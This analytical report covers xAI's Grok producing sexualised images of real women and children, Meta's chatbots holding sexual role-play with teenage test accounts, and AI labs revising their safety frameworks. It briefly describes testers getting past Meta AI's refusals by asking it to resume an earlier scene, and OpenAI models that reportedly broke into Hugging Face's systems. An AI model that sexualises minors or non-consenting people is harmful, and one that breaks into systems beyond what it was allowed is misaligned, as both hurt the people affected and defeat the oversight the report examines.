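In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok made the images and posted them publicly, including some of children. Grok was doing what users asked with an image-editing feature xAI had chosen to offer, so this time the company could not plausibly blame a stray instruction.

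xAI answered journalists with an automatic message that accused the "legacy media" of lying. On 3 January 2026 Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. As in July, he located the problem in what users asked for. Punishing users afterwards also does little for a woman whose altered picture is already circulating, and many of the images were degrading without clearly being illegal everywhere.

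On 9 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify, but the British government called it insulting to victims. Musk accused the government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced his own investigation on 14 January. The same day, X said that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It said it would also block the creation of such images where they were illegal.

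Musk wrote that day that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. His reply addressed only part of the critics' complaint, which also covered sexualised pictures of clothed or partly clothed children and of adults who had not consented.

After two weeks of public anger, xAI had issued a warning to users and introduced a paywall. It adopted the restriction critics had asked for only once governments had cut off access or threatened large fines, and the part about local law was plainly written with regulators in mind. Public and government pressure are hard to separate completely, since the regulators were responding to the same outcry. But xAI had known about the images for weeks, and the main change by mid-January was the investigations.

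Reuters reporters tested the new rule with photographs of themselves and colleagues. In early February they reported that Grok's public account had largely stopped producing such images, but that the chatbot itself still often made them, even when told that the person had not consented. The European Commission had opened an investigation on 26 January. xAI's published prompts did not help in judging the fix, because the company had last updated them before the scandal began.

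## Meta's replies over chatbot rules for children, 2025

In 2025 Meta faced complaints about sexual content in its chatbots' conversations with children. In April The Wall Street Journal reported that the bots engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, and Meta dismissed the newspaper's tests as contrived. In August Reuters reported that an internal Meta rulebook allowed romantic conversations with children, and Meta called those passages a mistake. The company then restricted teenagers' use of its chatbots in several steps, the biggest of which came days before a trial.

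Meta offers two kinds of chatbot. Meta AI is a general assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. AI characters are personas with their own pictures and life stories. Users have made many of them with a Meta tool called AI Studio. Some of Meta's later restrictions applied only to the characters.

### The Journal's tests and Meta's first reply

Wall Street Journal reporters held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's bots over several months after hearing that Meta staff were worried. *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. Some bots did so in the voices of celebrities, although Meta had assured those celebrities that it would prevent this. Meta AI often refused or changed the subject, but testers could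 regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

A Meta spokesman called this use of the product "so manufactured that it’s not just fringe, it’s hypothetical". Meta added that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

Meta had a point about frequency, since reporters who set out to provoke a chatbot cannot show how often children have such conversations. But a rate of 0.02%, or one response in 5,000, can still mean many sexual responses. If teenagers received 100 million responses in those 30 days, 20,000 would have been sexual. The percentage also leaves out children who had registered as adults.

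The tests were better evidence of whether the safeguards worked, because safeguards have to hold when users try to get around them. The spokesman referred to people who "spend hours manipulating our products", but a Meta employee had warned in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even after a user said they were 13.

Meta still made changes after the Journal shared its findings. It created a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which did not go beyond kissing, and it sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Anyone with a test account could check both changes. In the days before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI still often allowed romantic role-play when a user claimed to be underage. A sexualised character posing as a schoolgirl, which the Journal had reported to Meta in February, also remained available.

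404 Media then reported that Instagram was blocking minors from AI Studio. The article may not have caused this, since the Journal reported that Zuckerberg had already agreed to bar teenage accounts from user-made characters, after a long staff campaign that drew in senior executives in late 2024.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg on 29 April, three days after the Journal's report (*Blackburn, Blumenthal Demand Accountability from Meta Following Bombshell Report*, 2025). State attorneys general followed with a letter on 27 May, which cites the report and notes that nearly a billion people were using Meta's assistant each month (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025).

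### The rulebook and the claim that it was a mistake

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages (carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The document set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

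Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies, and have been removed". He added that Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children.

This could be true only if the approvers missed the passages or somebody added them later, and either is possible in a document of that length. Stone gave The Verge a fuller explanation, according to a copy of its article on techyes. He said hundreds of "examples, notes, and annotations" existed separately from the policies and reflected teams "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios". He did not say who had written the notes in question or how long they had been there, information that would have helped outsiders judge his account.

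His distinction between policies and examples also matters less in practice than it may seem. Contractors who rate a chatbot's answers must decide whether each one is acceptable, and an example settles that more directly than a general ban does. Where the two conflicted, the example may well have influenced the chatbot more.

The rulebook also set limits on these conversations, such as a ban on certain sexual descriptions of children under 13, so somebody had thought about how far a chatbot could go with a child. An accidental error is therefore unlikely, although a few people could still have made a bad decision that their superiors overlooked.

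Stone also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. This was a considerable concession, because another company statement in April had called the behaviour hypothetical. The admission leaves unclear what Meta had failed to enforce, because if contractors were working from a rulebook that permitted romantic conversations with children, a chatbot that held one was doing what its trainers had accepted.

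Reuters had also asked about rules that let chatbots write demeaning statements about racial groups in some circumstances, and false stories about real people if a disclaimer went with them. Meta did not comment on these examples, and Stone said the company had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta was still working on the document, so it may have changed them later. But it had removed the passages about children within weeks of Reuters' questions, and the fact that it left the others in place suggests that it did not regard them as errors.

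Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She pointed out that a platform is in a different position when it produces troubling content itself than when it lets a user post it. Meta had spent years defending its decisions to let users post such content, but its usual arguments about users' freedom of speech apply less well to text that its own software generates.

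Meta declined to release the revised rules, so outsiders could not verify that it had removed the passages. Willison (2025) found it understandable but frustrating that Meta had kept such a document confidential, because rulebooks like this are some of the best available descriptions of how a chatbot will behave. Even the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish may leave out the detailed guidance their contractors use.

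In a letter on his office's website, Senator Edward Markey accused Meta of leaving the rules unrevised until Reuters made them public. Meta said it acted slightly earlier, when Reuters sent its questions. This helps Meta's case only a little, because even by that account a reporter's inquiry led to the correction, not the company's own review. Markey had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots as early as September 2023.

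### What court documents revealed about the decisions

More evidence emerged in January 2026 from a lawsuit in which New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accuses Meta of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. A court filing made public on 26 January quotes internal emails and messages that his office had obtained. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) reproduces Reuters' account of the filing.

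The messages date from early 2024, when Meta was releasing its AI characters. In January the head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, also thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise, and he predicted a backlash.

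An employee wrote in February 2024 that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and "non-censorship". In March two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls, and that staff were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use.

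Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering restrictions for younger users. The February message did show this. The filing contains nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself, so its account of his views comes from what employees recorded or passed on. Both sides chose what to emphasise, and the full correspondence might look different.

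Still, the messages make it harder to believe that the passages in the rulebook were a mistake. They describe leaders who wanted to keep explicit conversations away from younger teenagers but were prepared to allow romantic ones, and the rulebook drew a similar line. This is consistent with what the Journal reported in April 2025. People inside Meta told the paper that Zuckerberg had complained in 2023 that the chatbots were too cautious, and that the company then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. None of the messages Reuters quotes shows who wrote the passages about children.

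### The restrictions for teenagers

In late August 2025 Meta announced what it called temporary changes. G4Media's *Meta limitează chatboturile AI pentru adolescenţi*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's, says the company would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with minors and to avoid romantic conversations with them. Teenagers could use only characters meant for education or developing skills. The changes would reach English-speaking countries over the following weeks, and Meta gave no end date.

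That same week Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, published a risk assessment of Meta AI. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use the assistant and that Meta needed to rebuild it completely. The group tested the assistant before the new training could take effect, so its findings do not show whether the changes worked.

On 17 October, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that parental controls would arrive in early 2026. Parents would be able to block individual characters or turn off private chats with all of them, and to see the topics their children discussed with the bots. Mosseri and Wang also listed the August limits on characters and on talk of self-harm among the existing protections, so these measures, which Meta had called temporary,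 were still in place.

Parents could switch off the characters, but the Associated Press (2025) noted that they could not turn off Meta AI itself. Meta wanted teenagers to keep access to information and help with learning, which is reasonable if the assistant works as intended. But Meta AI had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts that the Journal had set up as 13-year-olds, and Common Sense Media had just rated it unfit for minors.

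Meta announced on 23 January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide within weeks, until it finished a new version. The suspension covered people who had given a teenager's birthday and those Meta's software flagged as suspected teenagers. According to Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*, Meta had not yet launched the controls it promised in October and would now build them into the new version.

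| Date | Change | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Meta AI limits sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors | The bot's answers, with a test account |
| August 2025 | Meta removes passages from the rulebook | Nothing, since Meta withheld the new text |
| Late August 2025 | New training on self-harm and romance; fewer characters for teenagers | The answers and the list of characters, with a test account |
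| October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls | Nothing until they launched |
| January 2026 | Meta suspends teenagers' access to all characters | Whether a teenager's account can open one |
| July 2026 | Alerts to parents about chats on suicide or self-harm | Whether an alert arrives, with linked test accounts |
| October 2026 | Parents can see topics, but not conversations, in the Meta AI app | The parent's view, with linked test accounts |

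The January suspension is the easiest of these to verify, because a tester only has to check whether the characters are available to an account, without interpreting a chatbot's answers or repeating a conversation many times. Like OpenAI's rules for teenagers, the suspension works only if the company knows users' ages. In mid-July nothing in the company's post indicated that the characters had returned, so the suspension had apparently lasted nearly six months.

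The last two entries come from Social Media Today. In *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, Hutchinson (2026) reported the alerts nearly ten months after OpenAI introduced similar ones with its parental controls. In *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, Hutchinson (2026) described the topic view, which Mosseri and Wang announced a year earlier.

### Which pressure fits the timing

Pressure from the press best fits the timing and content of Meta's first two changes. In April, Meta altered its products after the Journal sent it the paper's findings and before any senator wrote to the company. In August, it cut the passages from its rulebook after Reuters asked about them and before the public knew they existed. Both times, Meta fixed roughly what the reporters had asked about.

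Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta after the Reuters report. On 25 August attorneys general from 42 states and two territories wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids*). Meta's new restrictions came within days and covered suicide and self-harm as well as romance. Suicide and self-harm had not been the main subject of the Reuters report, but the Raines had sued OpenAI on 26 August, and Meta may have wanted to avoid a similar case.

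ETCentric's *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry* notes that the parental controls followed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into Meta and five other companies, which began in September. The controls also came less than three weeks after OpenAI released its own. It is unclear from the timing whether the regulator or the competitor mattered more. But if Zuckerberg had rejected such controls in March 2024, Meta almost certainly had the idea before either event.

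The January suspension came days before the New Mexico trial was due to begin and shortly before another trial over social media addiction. Meta told TechCrunch it acted because parents had asked for more insight and control, according to The Hans India's *Meta Pauses AI Character Access for Teens Ahead of New Safety Update*. That explains why Meta was building a new version, but preparing for trial better explains why it withdrew the old one first, since companies can usually keep a product running while they work on its replacement. Meta may also have been partly following the industry, as Character.AI had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in October.

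### Verdicts and a settlement in 2026

Meta's later court cases mostly concerned the design of its social networks. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent for designing platforms that harm young people, and awarded a combined $6 million to a woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Thousands of similar lawsuits were still pending in May, according to The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

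In August 2026 Meta settled a federal case with a large group of states for up to $17 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. ABC News' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026) lists changes including a two-hour daily limit on Instagram and Facebook for teenagers, but none involving AI characters. The settlement leaves open claims from certain other state investigations, identified in a separate letter. PPC Land (2026) notes that the letter is not attached to the judgment, so it is unclear whether any of those investigations concern chatbots.

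Some of the terms could still affect how well Meta's chatbot restrictions work. Within a year, the company must introduce age checks that meet set error rates. A commercial system, for example, may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults. Outside specialists will test the checks every year. If Meta used the same checks for its chatbots, outsiders would have a measure of how many teenagers get past the restrictions.

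The settlement also gives an independent auditor wide access to information and bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). When the Journal ran its tests, Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and did not mention romantic role-play. If the ban on misleading statements covers chatbots, the states could take Meta back to court over a similar guide.

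## Safety frameworks rewritten under criticism

Safety frameworks are public, unlike Meta's internal chatbot rulebook, whose contents the public learned from a news report. Anyone can therefore compare two versions of a framework and see what a company has removed. Between October 2024 and September 2025, all five developers published or revised one, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its own again. Critics noticed that companies removed some rules shortly before those rules would have started to constrain them. The companies replied that early rules had been unworkable, that they now understood the risks better, or that one careful developer could not make the world safer alone.

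### From threshold to safeguard

In a safety framework, a company promises that if tests show a model has a dangerous capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, training it further.

To assess biological weapons risk under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first runs automated tests of how much a model could help at each stage, from the initial idea to the release of an agent. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest danger. If a model reaches them, experts may investigate further, for instance with laboratory studies. As under the first framework, an internal advisory group then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders decide.

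A company can loosen a promise in its safety framework by raising the threshold, using an easier test, requiring less protection or adding an exception. It can also keep the wording and interpret it more generously. Some loosening is reasonable, because the companies wrote their first frameworks for models that nobody had built yet. Outsiders can judge changes in wording, but they rarely see enough of the tests to know whether those have become easier.

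### Anthropic's missed procedures and the ASL-3 decision

Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy on 15 October 2024 and admitted that it had not fully complied with the old one. In its public log of versions, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortcomings:

- it finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline;
- it replaced the tasks it used to test autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required;
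- some tests left out basic ways of getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers;
- tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for, a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic said that all of these posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe about the three-day delay but less so about the third item, because a test that fails to bring out a model's full abilities can miss a dangerous ability. The company had disclosed this testing gap in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the model.

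The admission was unusual because outsiders could not have discovered most of these lapses. But Anthropic mostly resolved them by changing the rules. It extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that rushing tests makes them worse, and noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

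The policy was first seriously tested in May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would give real help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. It therefore released the model on 22 May under ASL-3, its stricter tier of safeguards, though it had not established that the model needed them. ASL-3 limits misuse mainly through classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It also protects the model's weights against theft.

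Eight days earlier, on 14 May, Anthropic had narrowed the second part. The security standard had always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, complained on X that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

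Anthropic called the revision minor. It can fairly say that the standard was never meant to stop the most capable attackers, and that stopping ordinary criminals is still worthwhile. But an employee who already has access is an obvious threat to model weights, and in October 2024 the company had listed a programme against insider threats among its plans for ASL-3. The revision let Anthropic claim to meet the standard without showing that these measures would stop a sophisticated insider, though it does not mean that the company dropped them. The timing supports Greenblatt, because Anthropic found the requirement unrealistic a week before a release, when it had a strong reason to do so.

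### OpenAI drops persuasion and makes allowance for rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its framework on 15 April 2025. It kept three "tracked" categories, in which reaching a threshold triggers safeguards: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It dropped persuasion as a category and moved nuclear and radiological weapons, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, to a list of topics for further research.

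In the first version, OpenAI had treated persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk, for example if a model could sway opinion across a whole country. It now tracked only capabilities that could cause "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit this definition and that society had to deal with much of the problem. It would rely on its bans on political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

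Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that recent OpenAI models had already reached "medium" on persuasion. Under the 2023 framework, a score one level higher could have blocked a release. This does not show that OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework for that reason. OpenAI's argument for the change has some force, because a company can catch an influence campaign by watching how people use a model. But that works only if the persuasion is weak enough for people to notice and resist. A framework is supposed to track a capability before it becomes dangerous, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion while the scores were rising.

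OpenAI also abolished the "low" and "medium" levels because, it wrote, they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Two months earlier, it had told the public that these levels decided which models it could release. Fortune (2025) presented the change as a loosening, since OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. This overstates the difference, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could pass under either version. The main loss is that the new rule no longer requires a particular score, only safeguards that OpenAI itself judges to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the new text is a weak commitment because it leaves so unclear how certain OpenAI has to be.

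The most criticised addition allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

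Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. Criminals will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's extra protection prevents little harm. OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be the more protective of the two. The reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every developer adopts it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. The condition about public acknowledgement is valuable because it would at least show outsiders that this had begun. Anthropic's October 2024 policy already contained a similar allowance.

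The new version was stricter in some ways. OpenAI now had to write a report on the safeguards for each dangerous model, matching them to the ways harm could occur. If a model reached the "Critical" level in any category, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The Decoder noted, however, that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing since GPT-4.

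A dispute in 2026 showed how much a safety framework's requirements depend on interpretation. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. At that level, its framework calls for safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting harmfully) before large-scale use inside the company. Safety experts said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only to models that can also work independently for long periods, which this one had not been shown to do.

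The framework partly supports OpenAI, because it describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But that phrase is in the description of the risk, and the list of required safeguards next to it contains no such condition, so the critics had the better reading. By July the argument was harder to make for OpenAI's newer models, because the ones that broke into Hugging Face's systems had reportedly operated on their own for days.

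### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. In February it recommended a level of security for each dangerous capability and added an approach for handling models that might deceive their developers. It also wrote that some protections would help society only if all relevant developers adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did. This caveat is broader than OpenAI's exception, because Google listed no conditions it would have to meet first. The argument is strongest for securing model weights, since protecting one company's model does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable one from another.

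Google's September revision was mostly stricter. The company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. Google also began to address models that might resist being corrected or shut down, and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments. It attributed these changes to its research and discussions with experts. The EU's code of practice had named harmful manipulation as a risk in July, which is at least as likely an explanation.

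Meta published its first framework in February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, the deadline under the Seoul commitments. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta will not release it until it has reduced the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" such an attack, Meta will stop developing it. The word "uniquely" sets a high bar, because a model that merely matched another available tool would not meet it. Meta defended its approach by arguing that developers have to weigh a model's benefits along with its risks. The framework does give Meta, a company known for open models, written grounds for keeping one closed. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's text had partly informed its own criteria for which risks to track.

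xAI took longest. In February 2025 it released a draft that applied only to future models it was not yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI did not publicly explain the delay. It released Grok 4 in July with no final framework in place, and dated the finished text 20 August, the same date as Grok 4's late model card.

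The final framework sets numerical limits, which some competitors' frameworks do not. For example, xAI's model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests that it is supposed to refuse. But some limits are lax. On a test of whether a model knowingly makes false statements under pressure, xAI accepts any rate below one in two. A precise threshold helps only if a model that passes it is reasonably safe, and a model that lies in 45% of such cases would pass this one.

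### Anthropic gives up the pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The pledge lasted until 24 February 2026, when the company published version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the pledge as covering both development and deployment. The new version drops the pledge, as PC Gamer reported, and would not require Anthropic to stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

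Anthropic (2026) defended the change at length in the post announcing it. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event, which it could use to persuade governments and other developers to act. In practice the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models become available before such trials end.

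Two weeks earlier, for example, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of entry-level AI researchers, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, partly to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

Ambiguity is a poor reason to give up a pause, however, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. Anthropic's stronger argument was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the security needed against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security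 agencies. Anthropic added that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. It could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said that this would have undermined their purpose.

If no company can build the safeguards, the old pledge would have forced Anthropic to stop for an unknown period while others continued. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The argument has force if Anthropic's rivals are less careful and would take its place. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and the pledge was meant for situations where safeguards fall behind capabilities. If a company withdraws a promise to stop before it has to stop, the promise has no effect on what the company builds. Withdrawing the pledge may also have deprived the industry of a precedent, since governments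 would have found a real pause by a leading developer much harder to ignore than another warning.

The 2023 policy had also required Anthropic to define its fourth safety level before training a model at the third, ASL-3. In March 2025 the company described capabilities that would call for safeguards beyond ASL-3, but it had not settled what those safeguards would be. In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined".

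In place of the pledge, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public but not binding, and grade its own progress. Every three to six months, it must also publish a report on its models' risks and any gap between its safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts will review the report with few or no redactions.

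These documents give critics more to assess than the old policy did, but some of the goals are easy to achieve. By 2 April Anthropic had met two of them, including one to launch some ambitious research projects on security. Launching the projects does not show that they will succeed, and Anthropic replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

Later versions contained smaller changes. After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and the clarification did not restore an obligation to pause. Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying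 the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about.

### Which revisions tightened the rules

Most of the revisions moved in both directions, but the rules that could stop a company generally became weaker while those on assessing and reporting risk became stronger:

| Revision | Earlier rule | Later rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests every three months | Tests every six months | Looser |
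| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No recommended security level for each capability | Security levels, partly dependent on what others do | Mixed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion can block a release | Usage rules and monitoring deal with persuasion | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No stated exception for rivals' conduct | Safeguards may fall if a rival's are weaker | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No separate report on safeguards | A report for each dangerous model | Tighter |
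| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard covers most insiders | It excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders | Looser |
| xAI, August 2025 | A draft for future models | A final text with numerical limits | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for manipulation | A threshold for manipulation | Tighter |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | No general duty to pause | Looser |
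| Anthropic, February 2026 | No regular risk reports | Reports every three to six months, some with outside review | Tighter |

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The panel includes prominent advocates of stricter rules, but the published texts largely support its conclusion about Anthropic and OpenAI.

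Few of these changes gave critics what they had asked for. xAI finished its framework after the Midas Project drew attention to the missed deadline, though it had also promised one at Seoul and had signed the safety chapter of the EU code weeks earlier. Anthropic's April 2026 clarification is the only change a company openly attributed to readers' comments, and it altered little. Companies made the large revisions mainly to address problems they had met in applying their own rules, and critics then objected to the solutions.

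### When a framework changed a release

The frameworks have still affected what companies did. Anthropic developed new classifiers for Opus 4 to comply with ASL-3, and anyone using the model can encounter them. Google ran extra tests on Deep Think in 2025 after the model reached an early-warning threshold.

The most consequential case so far is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

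Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what this involved. The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also extended automated monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

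On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse requests that tried to get round the cyber safeguards, and it refused 91.5% of them in the company's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

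OpenAI did not follow its framework quite as written. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but the company delayed only parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. OpenAI then judged Astra under the old thresholds. A lenient reader could say that OpenAI specified the safeguards in its posts, so no halt was needed. Even on that reading, OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged that it had met it within the same few weeks.

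The framework was also not the only cause of the slowdown. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both Astra's test results and a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The two-week pause began after the break-in. The limits on who can use Astra's cyber abilities are easier to attribute to the framework, since Astra had no part in the break-in.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the group that assesses catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI reorganised the people who run its tests for these risks just before those tests produced their most serious result so far.

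OpenAI has since delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. Each model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. These rules cover more than the 2025 framework, which focused on release for all but Critical models.

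### Laws that require a framework

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have a safety framework, so they can no longer simply withdraw theirs. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul commitments had included much the same explanation as a voluntary promise. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must give regulators a framework and, where necessary, publish a summary.

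These laws can't explain the revisions of October 2024 or of April and May 2025, which came before the EU finished its code and before California's governor signed SB 53. They are a likely reason for later additions and for all the frameworks still being online. They let companies choose most of the content. A developer must have thresholds and procedures, but neither California nor the EU requires the pause that Anthropic dropped. Anthropic considers the laws a success for its policy, because voluntary frameworks such as its own helped to shape them.

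OpenAI responded to the laws by publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It is OpenAI's official framework under California law and its public summary for the EU. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

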